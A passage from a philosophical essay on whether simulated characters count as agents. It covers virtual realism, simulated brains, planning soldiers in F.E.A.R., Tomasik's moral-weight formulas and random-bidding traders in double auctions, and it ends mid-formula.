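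On both views, a real person acts for a reason, but the two describe her action differently. Suppose a player presses a key and her avatar opens a door. Velleman would say that she performed the fictional act of opening it. Fisher would say that she pressed a key and thereby prompted people to imagine a door opening. Fisher's description is simpler, but it still has to mention the door, because the same key might fire a gun elsewhere in the game and she pressed it to get into the next room.

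Neither view makes the avatar an agent. Velleman points out that an idle avatar looks just like a non-player character, but when its player walks away, nothing in it continues to make choices. In Poole and Mackworth's terms for robots, the avatar is a body and the player supplies the controller.

### Whether virtual things are real

Chalmers goes further than Velleman and holds that virtual objects and events are themselves real, a position he calls virtual realism. *Reality+* does not rely on a single definition of "real". Steffen Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, sets out the five marks of reality that it uses instead:

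- Existence: Joe Biden exists and Santa Claus does not.
- Causal power: a real thing can affect other things or be affected by them.
- Mind-independence: it doesn't need anyone's mind in order to exist.
- Non-illusoriness: it is roughly as we believe it to be.
- Genuineness: it is a real instance of its kind, as a counterfeit Rolex is not.

Chalmers argues that if we had lived in a simulation all our lives, the things around us would have all five marks, because what we had always called "cars" would have been digital. A car in an ordinary virtual world has only the first four. It exists on a server, stops other virtual cars, stays there when the user takes off the headset, and doesn't fool anyone who knows how headsets work. But it isn't a genuine car, since the user has physical cars to compare it with. Chalmers calls this "80% realism".

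His main argument is about causes. Chalmers, in *Le virtuel et le réel*, the French version of lectures he gave in Lisbon in 2016, reasons as follows:

1. Virtual objects have certain causal powers, such as the power to affect users and other virtual objects.
2. Digital objects, meaning data structures in a computer, really have those powers, and nothing else does.
3. Therefore virtual objects are digital objects.

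When an avatar picks up a coin in Second Life, for example, one data structure changes another. Chalmers admits that this does not refute the fictionalist, who can answer that a virtual coin has causal powers only within a story, as Gandalf does. He replies that if real objects already have all the powers that virtual objects seem to have, there is little reason to add fictional objects as well.

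A fictionalist might also argue that a user's avatar is not a real thing, because it is a dragon and no real thing is a dragon. Chalmers answers by distinguishing physical properties from virtual ones. There are many virtual dragons, which are data structures, but no physical ones. He treats colour in the same way. A virtual rose is virtually red, meaning that it produces experiences of red under the normal conditions for virtual reality. It is not red in the ordinary sense, because nobody who looked at the circuits would see anything red.

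Koch's objection is harder to answer. Suppose two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a scene in which one saves the other's life. The two people exist, affect each other, don't depend on anyone's mind and deceive nobody, so they have the first four marks of reality. Yet the rescue is fictional, so those four marks can't show that something isn't fiction. The argument about causal powers also fails, because it would equally prove that the person dressed as Gandalf is Gandalf.

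Chalmers had anticipated part of this. He agrees that role-playing involves fiction, but attributes the fiction to the role-playing, not the virtual setting. When two friends meet in Second Life to talk about the weather, he sees no fiction in it. Koch grants that the conversation is real, but imagines it taking place in a cosy café near a beach, where a waiter brings the friends coffee. The café, the beach and the coffee all seem to be fictions. Chalmers could reply that it is a real virtual café near a real virtual beach, but by his own account it would still not be a genuine café. Koch seems right that people who ask whether the café is real mostly want to know whether it is a genuine café.

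Chalmers offers a rule for when a virtual version of something is genuine, which is the question still to be settled for agents. He counts a virtual library as a library, but not a virtual kitten as a kitten. His rule extends his earlier test of organizational invariance to cover kinds that depend partly on minds. A virtual version of something is genuine if being that kind of thing depends only on abstract causal organization and mental states. Actions probably meet this condition, so Chalmers holds that virtual actions are actions, provided the relevant mental states are present.

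A player has those mental states because the player has a brain. Fictionalists don't deny this, or that the data structures exist and affect one another. A fictionalist could therefore call Guy's body, clothes and street imaginary and still accept that a real program selects what he does next. The remaining dispute is about whether a simulated brain would have any mental states.

### Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers on simulated brains

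The game scholar Jesper Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, argues against Chalmers that virtual worlds always implement only some features of what they represent. A car in a racing game may have working brakes but no engine oil. For a simulated brain, it matters a great deal whether the simulation leaves out something the mind depends on.

Godfrey-Smith thinks it probably would. *Reality+* asks the reader to imagine a computer that perfectly simulates every neuron in a brain and every physical process that affects how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith questions whether "perfectly" has a clear meaning here. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the simulation than in the brain, or two processes that should coincide are slightly out of step, the system functions slightly differently. He concludes that a simulation can only be more or less similar to a brain and never becomes a perfect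 duplicate.

Godfrey-Smith's bet about which details matter is that felt experience depends on two kinds of electrical activity together. Bruno van Swinderen, who studies the brains of flies, distinguishes the two. One consists of the spikes that neurons fire, which pass from cell to cell. The other consists of slower oscillations across large regions, in which ions move rhythmically through cell membranes without setting off a spike. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes alter the oscillations. A neuron that fires at one moment can take part in the activity of one group of cells, and if it fires slightly later, in that of another.

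A computer could calculate all this by storing a voltage for each point in the brain and rapidly updating the values. According to Godfrey-Smith, that would only represent the oscillations. To realize them, the machine would need its own physical process, with parts related in the right way. He therefore also rejects Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument for simulated minds. Replacing neurons with chips would change a person's behaviour, at first by perhaps a millisecond or a millimetre, so we can't assume that the experience stays the same.

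Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a simulation only has to be humanlike. It need not copy any actual person or be infinitely precise. Brains are noisy, so any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later and the person would still have behaved sensibly. A simulation therefore needs to reproduce timing only to within that noise. The replacement argument doesn't need identical behaviour either, as long as people with artificial neurons don't start reporting that their experiences are fading. Chalmers thinks such replacements may happen in the coming decades and provide some evidence.

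Chalmers answers the objection that a simulation merely represents oscillations by arguing that parts of the computer really affect other parts, in real patterns of oscillation. At some level of abstraction, he says, the computer has the same dynamics as the neurons. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about which level of abstraction matters for consciousness.

The point about noise answers the worry about milliseconds well, at least for behaviour. It is a weaker answer to the worry about oscillations, because a simulation could track every ion to any desired accuracy and still contain no moving ions. Godfrey-Smith adds in his reply that he never took humanlike simulation to require perfection. He was criticising the claim in *Reality+* that a perfect simulation "will behave exactly like me", which Chalmers had used as a reason to believe that simulated brains could be conscious. They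 were mainly debating how probable it is that we are simulated ourselves, but Godfrey-Smith also puts the probability that roughly humanlike experience is possible in a simulation at 10%. Chalmers favours the view that it is possible and treats biological theories as serious alternatives.

If Godfrey-Smith is right, a pure sim would probably feel nothing. It could still jump out of the way of a simulated car, and so be an agent in the modest sense. Whether its jump would count as an action by Chalmers's rule depends on whether the relevant mental states have to be conscious.

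### The objection from integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, leads to a more radical objection. It implies that a program on an ordinary computer has no causal existence of its own, so no simulated person would exist to feel or decide anything.

The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. One measures this power by working out how much the present state of the system's parts constrains their past and future states, then cutting the system in two where the cut makes the least difference. The amount lost is the system's integrated information, written Φ. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting the connection removes their influence on each other, so Φ is above zero. If the first switch sets the second but the second doesn't affect the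 first, Φ is zero. When several overlapping systems have integrated information, only the one with the most exists as an entity in its own right.

In a conventional processor, each transistor affects only a few others, and instructions pass through the same circuits step by step. Tononi and his colleagues analysed a very simple computer of this kind while it simulated a small network of logic gates. The network formed an integrated whole. The computer went through equivalent states but consisted of many small systems with very little integrated information, and running a different program would not have changed this. They also hold that only what exists in its own right can truly cause anything. On this view, Guy would not decide to cross the street, because only small groups of transistors would have causal powers of their own.

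According to the theory, a machine whose physical circuits were connected like neurons could be conscious even if it contained no living cells. Godfrey-Smith notes in a footnote that the neuroscientist Christof Koch stopped stressing the brain's biological details when he took up the theory.

In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers also ties computation to causal structure, but he accepts a higher-level pattern in how the computer's parts behave. Tononi accepts only the level at which a system has the most causal power over itself. This stricter standard has odd results. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a suitably connected array of logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that such an array would be conscious.

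The program does cause things in the everyday sense of "cause". If someone changes the stored position of the car, Guy stops at the kerb instead of crossing, and a programmer who wants to correct Guy's behaviour has to change the program but not the transistors. The modest definition of an agent requires causation only in this sense.

The objection would also apply to a robot that crossed a real street under the control of an ordinary processor, so it has little to do with simulation. If the theory is correct, moving Guy's program from the game into such a robot would not give him a causal existence of his own, but building his simulated neurons as physical circuits might.

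## A computer-controlled character in a video game

Non-player characters in actual games have far simpler controllers than a simulated brain. Programmers wrote them, so anyone with the code can check what a character's behaviour depends on and how the program selects its actions. Some characters hardly select anything, while others plan a sequence of steps and revise it when a step fails.

### From turning at walls to planning

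A Goomba, an enemy in Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros.*, walks in one direction until it meets an obstacle, then turns round. The program repeatedly adds the Goomba's horizontal speed to its position, checks the tile ahead of it, and reverses its direction if that tile is solid. The position of Mario, the player's character, doesn't affect the Goomba's movement. Tomasik (2014), an essay on whether video-game characters matter morally, compares a Goomba to a bouncing ball. The Goomba does have the kind of loop that an agent needs, since turning round changes which tiles the program checks next. But unlike a thermostat, which tends to bring a room to 20 degrees, the Goomba doesn't tend to bring about any particular state, so it is hard to say what its goal would be.

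The Hammer Bros. in the same game turn to face Mario, and they chase him if he waits long enough. If he jumps over one, it turns around. It pursues a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, because Mario's jump leaves it facing away from him and it corrects this by turning.

The monsters in the shooter *Doom 3* can do more. Tomasik cites routines from the game's source code, such as KickObstacles, FaceEnemy and MoveToAttackPosition, and regards them as very simple versions of things that animals do. These routines carry out actions, but something else has to choose among them. According to *Making DOOM 3 Mods*, a guide to modifying the game, the monsters' AI is in separate scripts. The C++ code that Tomasik cites is the "glue" that connects those scripts to the rest of the game, for example by finding routes across the map, so one has to read both the scripts and the C++ code to see how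 a monster chooses what to do.

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* (Monolith Productions, 2005) can also plan. Games usually controlled their characters with finite state machines, in which a programmer specifies in advance when a character switches between behaviours. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) proposed letting characters decide how to do something as well as what to do. A designer gives each character goals and actions. Each action has preconditions, effects and a numerical weight. For example, firing a gun requires a loaded weapon, and reloading produces one. The program then searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight.

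Suppose a soldier's goal is to kill an enemy and his weapon is loaded. He can attack from where he stands, or go to a sheltered position and attack from there. Attacking in the open takes fewer steps, but the developers gave it a weight of 5 and each of the other actions a weight of 1. The program selects the plan with the lowest total weight, so it chooses the plan that uses cover (1 + 1 = 2) whenever cover is available.

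A character's goals and its available actions are independent. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes placing a soldier, an assassin and a rat in the same warehouse with the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks around and shoots the player on sight. The assassin runs through the warehouse cloaked, sticks to a wall, and jumps down to attack with its fists. The rat cannot attack, so the search finds no plan for killing anyone, and the rat keeps patrolling. A character with no goals just stands there.

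### One decision at a closed door

A soldier in *F.E.A.R.* has a set of sensors, routines that examine the simulated world and store what they find in the soldier's working memory. One sensor tests whether a straight line from the soldier to an enemy is clear. When something important changes, the program works out which goal is now most relevant and plans only for that goal. In *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, Orkin (2005) describes a soldier's encounter with an enemy, the player, who is hiding in an office.

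| Stored facts | Active goal | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in a nearby office | Kill the enemy | Go to the player and attack at close range | The player slams the door and blocks it, so the planned path no longer works |
| A closed door is in the way | Get past the door | Kick it | The door stays shut, and the program stores the fact that it is impassable |
| The door is impassable | Kill the enemy | Go to the player by another route and attack | The new route leads to a window at the side of the office |
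| A window is in the way | Get past the window | Dive through it | The soldier is in the office and attacks |

At the third step, the program's main input is the stored fact about the door. The routes to the player go through the door or the window, and that fact rules out the door, so the program selects the window. The soldier runs to the side of the office, which changes what his sensors detect next. The door is still closed, as it was at the second step, but the soldier no longer kicks it. In Poole and Mackworth's notation, the percept p(t) is much the same, but the memory s(t) has changed, so the command c(t) changes too.

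The soldier therefore meets the modest definition of an agent. His goal came from a designer, but so did the thermostat's.

### Tomasik's argument that the difference is one of degree

Many people would say that none of this is real, because the soldier and the office are both make-believe. Tomasik's reply can be set out in four steps:

1. People and animals consist of simple physical parts, none of which thinks or feels. What we call real, such as a person or a chair, is a pattern in how those parts behave.
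2. A character's controller is also a pattern in physical parts. Its transistors are as real as neurons, and we could point to the ones involved.
3. The character's surroundings are physical too. The walls of a dungeon in *The Legend of Zelda* are states of the computer's circuits. They don't have the shape of a dungeon, but the game's code defines a mapping from circuits to walls, and the states that make up the character really are stopped by the states that make up a wall.
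4. So the character and its world are not unreal in a way that sets them apart from an animal in a forest. What remains is a difference in complexity, which is a matter of degree.

Tomasik's example is Link, the hero in the dungeon, whom the player controls, but the argument works equally well for the monsters.

For the third step, Tomasik needs only the claim that something physical stops the character, and this seems correct. If a programmer deleted the stored data for the wall, the character would walk straight on. The step doesn't show that the walls are real walls. Nobody could lean a ladder against them, and by Chalmers's test a wall, like a hurricane, is not an organizational invariant.

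The fourth step is more doubtful. Everything in a computer is physical, including a spreadsheet, so the first three steps don't show which programs resemble animals. For that, Tomasik relies on a list of features that characters share with animals. Characters select actions that serve a goal, and some use information about their own condition, such as how much more damage they can take (their hit points). He compares human sentience to a boulder and a present-day character's to perhaps a grain of sand. Someone who thinks that consciousness is either present or absent can accept every feature on the list and still deny that characters are sentient at all. The argument is stronger for agency, because selecting actions and recovering from obstacles clearly come in degrees.

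### A recording and a scripted death

Tomasik thinks that even if game characters deserve some concern, film characters don't, because a film misleads us about what is happening. The sword that seems to go through an actor's chest passes under his armpit, and the actor isn't in agony. A game character, however, really does lose hit points, in the sense that the stored number falls and the character's later behaviour changes with it.

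He also suggests testing whether the character would have reacted differently if the player had acted differently. If the player hadn't hit the character, it wouldn't have recoiled, and if the player had hit it somewhere else, it would have recoiled there. A film of the same fight would show the same recoil whatever anyone did. The test therefore distinguishes a game from a video of someone playing it, even if every image is identical. Chalmers's account of implementation relies on the same condition.

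A scripted death is a harder case, because it takes place inside a running game. Suppose the story requires a guard to die at the castle gate. When the player arrives, the guard clutches his side, says his last words and falls, whatever the player does. The game may redraw the scene each time to match the player's viewing angle, but the guard's movements depend on nothing that happens to him. He fails the test, and during the scene he is only a picture of an agent. If the same guard had fought the player a minute earlier, dodging when the player took aim, he would have passed it then. *F.E.A.R.*'s designers made a similar division, scripting individual characters only for story elements and leaving the rest to the planner.

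Most deaths in games are partly scripted. Whether and when an enemy dies depends on the player's shots, but its scream and fall may be a fixed animation. Tomasik points out that particular connections in the nervous system make a person in pain squint and scream, whereas a programmer can make a character squint and scream without anything corresponding to those connections.

Orkin gives an example from *No One Lives Forever 2*, an earlier Monolith game. When the player shot a man working at a desk, the man finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and only then fell to the floor. Each goal in that game had its own state machine, which had to return the character to a default posture before another goal could take over. The man died because he was shot, but what he did before falling depended on the desk and chair he was using. We therefore have to apply the test to each part of a character's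 behaviour separately.

Passing the test is not enough to make something an agent either. In the game *Crystal Caves*, each level has an air station that explodes if the player shoots it. The station passes the test because it would not have exploded otherwise, but it has no goal and does nothing to avoid the shot.

### Beliefs, goals and a falling stone

Dennett offers a way to decide when talk of goals is appropriate. We can predict what a thing will do in several ways, which he calls stances. With the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from physical causes, as we do with a planet. With the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those goals given what it believes. (Between the two is the design stance, with which we expect an alarm clock to ring because that is what its makers built it to do.)

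Tomasik applies the physical and intentional stances to game characters. In *Squirrel Eat Squirrel*, a 396-line teaching program, squirrels wander across the screen at random. The player's squirrel eats smaller ones and is hurt by larger ones. Crediting these squirrels with beliefs adds nothing, since colliding planets would behave in much the same way. Goombas also need only the physical stance. A Hammer Bro comes closer to the intentional stance, because we can naturally say that it believes Mario is on its left and wants to hit him with a hammer. The intentional stance is by far the easiest way to predict what the soldier outside the office will do.

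Searle would object that such goals are only "as-if". In a paper that Tomasik quotes, Searle distinguishes an animal's thirst, which is intrinsic, from a lawn's thirst, which is a figure of speech. He also contrasts the brain with the nerves of the gut, sometimes called a second brain. We may say the gut "decides" something, but he thinks nobody could seriously treat this as the same kind of thing as a person's decision.

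Searle argues that denying the distinction between real and as-if goals leads to an absurd result. Everything in the universe follows laws of nature, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or trying to achieve something. A dropped stone falls a distance of S = ½gt² in time t, and we could say that it does so because it wants to reach the centre of the earth. If there were no difference between real and as-if goals, the stone would really want this.

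Tomasik accepts the conclusion that Searle finds absurd. He thinks that goals are frames we impose on mechanical systems, and that they fit some systems better than others. An apple on a branch has the "goal" of falling in a very weak sense, but it lacks the intelligence to free itself from its stem. Human decisions are mechanical too. When someone chooses a college, inclinations towards several colleges compete in the brain, and the strongest wins.

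This answer is consistent, but if a stone has goals, then having goals no longer distinguishes agents from anything else, and we need to find another difference between the soldier and the stone. One is what happens when something blocks their way. A stone that lands on a table stays there, while the soldier who can't get through the door goes round to the window. Tomasik mentions this difference but doesn't want to rely on it too heavily, because Hammer Bros. are also bad at avoiding obstacles, and because a person can desperately want something that she has no means of achieving.

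Another difference is that the soldier's program contains a variable for whether his target is dead, and the planner searches for actions that would make it true. Nothing in a stone represents reaching the centre of the earth or searches for a way to get there. So Tomasik seems to overstate his case when he says that we impose goals on mechanical systems, because we can check whether a program contains a particular goal.

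Players of *F.E.A.R.* often misread what its soldiers are doing. Two soldiers may approach the player from opposite sides, as if they had agreed to surround him, but Orkin explains that the game has no flanking manoeuvre. Each soldier is moving to cover nearer the player, and the walls happen to send them round different sides. The last soldier left in a squad calls for reinforcements, but the developers wrote no way for him to summon any. When the player meets more soldiers later, he assumes that the call brought them. A player taking the intentional stance would credit the soldiers with a plan to surround him and a plan to reach cover, but the program contains only the plan to reach cover.

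Even a goal that does exist can require less than its name implies. Monolith's developers were surprised to see soldiers turn their heads to watch grenades land at a safe distance. The soldiers' goal was to escape danger, but they were too far from the grenade for running away or flinching to be valid actions, so the planner chose the next best action, looking at the disturbance. Running, flinching, investigating and looking all set the same variable, DisturbanceExists, to false, so looking at the grenade satisfied the goal. Just looking at a grenade would not satisfy a person's desire to be safe.

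Searle therefore has good reason to deny that the soldier wants to escape in the way a person does. But he needs a further argument to show that the soldier's goals are no more real than the stone's, because the variable guides the search whatever we call it.

### The character as a role

One could also deny that the soldier is an agent by saying that he is a part in a play. On this view, a program acts the part for the player's benefit, and the soldier no more makes choices than Hamlet does. Gordon and van Lent (2002) debate whether game developers should build characters on this model in *Virtual Humans as Participants vs. Virtual Humans as Actors*, a proposal for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

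Gordon asks the reader to imagine the thoughts of a computer-controlled teammate in a shooter such as *Quake* or *Unreal*. If the teammate is a simulated person, it might think that the blue team is on the run, that it can safely come out of hiding, and that it will follow its leader to victory. If it is an actor, it might think that the user hasn't noticed having an advantage, that attacking now would give the user an exhilarating battle, and that its character will probably die at a crucial moment for dramatic effect. Gordon adds that neither kind of thinking was remotely feasible for the games of the time.

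The two designs need different inputs and goals. A simulated person, or participant, should receive only what it could see or hear from where it stands. An actor can know everything that is happening, even behind it, and what comes next in the story, as long as it hides this knowledge from the audience. It also has goals that its character lacks, such as keeping the player entertained.

Gordon prefers actors because they give developers more control over the story. He also thinks that actors could one day play brilliant villains without being brilliant, as film actors do. Van Lent prefers participants in most cases, because an actor playing a soldier has to know both what a soldier knows and how to act, which takes more work to program. Players also complain about characters that "cheat" by using information they shouldn't have. He admits that actors are sometimes better, as in strategy games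 where the computer's side adjusts its attack to lose after a close battle.

The distinction comes from an argument about how to build characters, but it also helps to describe existing ones. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* are mostly participants. They learn about the player through sensors and plan for their own goals, not the player's enjoyment. Their speech is closer to acting. A soldier under fire who has no better position to move to says "I've got nowhere to go!", and Orkin explains that lines like this stop the player from thinking the soldier is stupid. The program chooses what the soldiers say after it has decided what they will do, so their conversation doesn't affect the fight.

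Describing a character as a role doesn't rule out agency in the game, because an actor playing a role is also an agent. A program that let the player win would be choosing actions to achieve a goal. But that goal would be the program's, and the character's wish to win would be fictional. This distinction between program and character is harder to apply when a language model plays the character, because the same model can play many parts.

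### Whether agency alone could matter morally

Even if the soldier is an agent, most people would say that killing him isn't even slightly wrong, because he feels nothing. Their answer assumes that only conscious beings have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake.

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor rejected that assumption. As Tomasik explains, Taylor held that every living thing has a good of its own, because we can benefit or harm it without reference to anything else. A tree can do well or badly even if it feels nothing. Taylor applied this only to living things, and left open whether self-regulating, goal-directed machines also have a good of their own.

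If they do, a lot of software will qualify. Tomasik observes that the intentional stance suits search engines, programs that divide work among servers, and corporations. It is also hard to say what would be good for a game character. If a designer deletes a soldier's goal of killing the player and leaves only the goal of patrolling, the same soldier will walk past the player without attacking. It seems odd that this edit should change what is good for the soldier, but anyone who equates a being's good with its goals would have to say that it does.

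Tomasik thinks that even simple systems have traces of the features we associate with consciousness, so he sees no sharp line between goals with feeling and goals without it. His position is therefore not quite that agency matters without consciousness. He concludes that present-day characters matter a tiny amount, comparing them to plants and ranking them below insects, though he allows that a few very elaborate ones might approach the simplest insects. He doesn't consider them an urgent problem, because games run mostly when people are playing them and contain few intelligent characters at a time. He is mainly concerned about future games, whose characters may be far more numerous and complex.

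Small amounts can add up, so it matters how we add them. Some people believe that minor pains never combine into something serious, however many there are. Tomasik thinks that this wouldn't excuse harm to game characters, and gives two formulas to explain why. Let wᵢ be the moral weight of character i, which depends on its complexity, let Sᵢ be how badly it suffers by its own standards, and let T be the threshold below which suffering doesn't count. He favours the first of these:

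Total = Σ wᵢ × (Sᵢ if Sᵢ > T, otherwise 0)

Total = Σ (wᵢ × Sᵢ if wᵢ × Sᵢ > T, otherwise 0)

Suppose a million characters die in a game, each with a weight of one millionth, a suffering of 90 and a threshold of 10. The first formula compares the suffering with the threshold before applying the weight, so every death counts and the total is 90. The second applies the weight first, which reduces each death to 0.00009, below the threshold, so the total is zero.

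The choice between them depends on whether 90 is a reasonable figure. Tomasik favors a high figure because a character would give up almost anything to avoid being shot if it could make such trades, but it can't. A soldier in *F.E.A.R.* runs from a grenade instead of following orders because escaping has the higher priority at that moment. This shows that escaping ranks higher, but not how bad anything is for him. Tomasik would probably reply that there is no fact about this to discover, since he thinks we decide how much to care about a physical system.

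Agency has since entered the debate about AI welfare. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat it as a possible route to moral status alongside consciousness. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and that AI companies should prepare for this now. Robust agency requires more than responding to inputs. On one account, a system has to pursue its goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding accounts also require it to reflect on those states. Long, Sebo and colleagues do not claim that such agency is definitely sufficient for moral status, but they think this is plausible enough to call for precautions.

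The soldier outside the office has stored facts, ranked goals and a plan, which correspond loosely to beliefs, desires and intentions, but he cannot consider whether the player is worth killing. If meeting the less demanding account were enough for moral status, a shooting game from 2005 might already contain beings that matter for their own sake, unless a stored fact such as "the door is impassable" is too simple to count as a belief.

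## Traders in a simulated market

Some of the simulated agents economists have built are much simpler than the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*, while others test their own rules and replace the ones that fail. In a market, unlike in a shooting game, we can measure success by adding up what all the traders gain. A high total doesn't show that the traders chose well, because an experiment published in 1993 found that traders who pick their prices at random can together gain as much as human traders.

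### One trade by hand

In a double auction, any buyer can post a bid and any seller can post an asking price at any time. A trade happens as soon as a bid equals or exceeds an asking price, at whichever price was posted first. Stock exchanges use versions of these rules. Suppose a simulated market has one buyer, who values a unit of some good at 10, and one seller, who can supply it at a cost of 6. Neither knows the other's figure.

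| Step | Order | Best bid | Best ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer bids 5 | 5 | None | No trade |
| 2 | Seller asks 9 | 5 | 9 | No trade |
| 3 | Buyer bids 7 | 7 | 9 | No trade |
| 4 | Seller asks 6.50 | 7 | 6.50 | Trade at 7 |

The buyer gains 10 − 7 = 3 and the seller gains 7 − 6 = 1, so the trade produces a surplus of 4. At a price of 9, the buyer would have gained 1 and the seller 3, so the price changes how they split the surplus but not its size.

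In the simulated market, a unit has moved from the seller's record to the buyer's, and a payment of 7 has moved the other way. The orders caused this trade, which would not have happened if the seller had asked 8 at the last step. Outside the simulation, nobody owes 7 or is better off by 4.

Laboratory markets with human traders are partly imaginary too. The economist Shyam Sunder ran several with his students at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the students traded an "unspecified good" that existed only as entries on their screens. But experimenters normally pay subjects according to their profits, so a person who gains 3 on the screen can take home real money, whereas the simulated buyer's gain remains a number.

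With more traders, the surplus depends on who trades with whom. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example with five buyers, who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The surplus is largest when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields (10 + 8 + 6) − (5 + 3 + 1) = 15. If instead the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, all five pairs avoid a loss but gain only 1 each. The total is then 5, so allocative efficiency, the actual surplus as a share of the largest possible one, is 33%.

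### Traders who bid at random

In 1989 Sunder was teaching a course on program trading. Twelve students first traded by keyboard, and prices soon settled close to the range of $82 to $86 that economic theory predicted. Sunder then asked the students to write programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common, but their prices also settled in that range, with more volatility. The students wanted to compete against a program by Sunder, so he and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote one with a single line of code. It chose prices at random and never offered to trade at a loss. When twelve copies traded with one another, prices also came close to the predicted range. Gode and Sunder assumed this was a bug and spent months looking for it.

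*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes the published experiment, in which Gode and Sunder compared three groups under the same auction rules. Each simulated market had six buyers and six sellers, and its trading periods lasted 30 seconds. The human market had 13 traders, and its periods lasted four minutes. According to a survey by Ladley, the human traders were graduate business students.

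| Traders | How they chose prices | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | Any price from 0 to 200 | 78.3% |
| Random, constrained | Buyers from 0 to their own value; sellers from their own cost to 200 | 98.7% |
| Human | By their own judgement | 97.6% |

The unconstrained traders' prices jumped around and never settled. The constrained traders' prices varied more than human traders' prices but moved towards the predicted price within each period, even though these traders had no memory of earlier prices.

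The auction turns random bids into an orderly result in three steps:

1. A buyer who values a unit at 150 draws bids between 0 and 150, which average 75. One who values it at 50 draws bids that average 25. The first buyer is therefore more likely to have the highest bid.
2. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask count, so the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first.
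3. The remaining buyers have lower values and the remaining sellers have higher costs. This narrows the range of prices at which anyone can still trade, and prices settle down.

Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and thinking had an effect of "second-order magnitude at best" on efficiency. A market can reach 98.7% efficiency without any intelligent choices, so that figure is not evidence that traders choose intelligently, though it doesn't show that the students weren't thinking either. The philosopher Andy Clark drew a wider lesson from this research, which Gallagher and Mastrogiorgio (2024) discuss in *Economic interactions that are beyond simulation*. He argued that where institutions impose strong constraints, individuals become "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine", and their psychology explains little about the outcome. But those individuals still make choices, so a market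 can contain agents even when its rules explain the result.

The result also depends on the auction's rules. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all standing bids and asks, and the traders then posted new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari tested this rule in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (2011), using 500 runs with 200 constrained random traders. Average efficiency was 91.0% with the rule and 49.7% when orders stayed on the books. Cancelling the orders gives traders who haven't yet traded another chance to draw a useful price; otherwise, each trader draws only once.

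In some markets, people clearly do better than random traders. Duffy describes one in which the experimenters replaced each unit as soon as somebody traded it, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. The random traders' prices showed no tendency to settle, but human traders easily found the equilibrium.

### Is the no-loss rule a choice?

Gode and Sunder regarded the constraint against losses as "market discipline", because a trader who made losses could not settle its accounts. Tubaro argues that the constraint belongs to the traders rather than the market. A trader who refuses every losing trade shows some rationality, even without maximizing profit, so Gode and Sunder's label for their traders, "zero-intelligence", is misleading.

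Tubaro seems to be right about this. In a market of people, only the seller can apply the rule against selling below cost, because the seller's cost of 6 is private information and an auctioneer who doesn't know it can't stop the seller from accepting 5. In a simulation, a programmer can put the rule in the code for either the auction or the trader, and the prices will be the same.

Still, a constrained random trader barely meets the modest definition of an agent. Its acts affect its later input, because after it sells one unit, the next has a different cost, which changes the range for its next ask. But other traders' bids don't affect the price it asks. A seller with a cost of 6 is as likely to ask 199 as 7, even if a buyer is offering 150. It avoids losses but does nothing to bring about a profit, so, like the Goomba, it has a feedback loop but no obvious goal.

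The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten made a small addition to the random traders. Their "zero-intelligence plus" traders aim for a certain profit on each unit and adjust that aim after seeing recent bids, asks and trades. Cliff and Bruten designed them because random traders' prices converge on the equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves have a suitable shape. In markets like Gode and Sunder's, where even random traders do well, we couldn't tell from the efficiency figure which kind of trader was present. We would have to look at how each one chose its prices.

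### Traders that test their own forecasts

The Santa Fe artificial stock market has traders that learn. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) asked what happens when investors have no agreed method of forecasting prices. Each investor then has to guess what the others expect, which depends on what they think everyone else expects, so investors can't work out the right forecast by reasoning alone. They can only try out hypotheses and keep the ones that work.

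The market has 25 traders, who divide their money between a safe bond and a stock with a fluctuating dividend. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, and each rule consists of a condition and a forecast. One rule might apply when the price has risen for three periods and is not too high relative to the dividend, and forecast that the next price plus dividend will be 96% of the current total. In each period:

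1. The program announces the dividend, and each trader finds the rules whose conditions match the present state of the market.
2. The trader combines the forecasts of the most accurate matching rules.
3. It works out how many shares it wants to hold.
4. The program sets the price at which the traders together want exactly the number of shares that exist.
5. The next price and dividend reveal how accurate the forecasts were, and the trader updates its record of each rule.

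Each trader also periodically discards rules that have performed badly and creates new ones by altering a surviving rule or combining parts of two. This procedure is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection.

The formula for the third step is

x = (F − p(1 + r)) / (λσ²)

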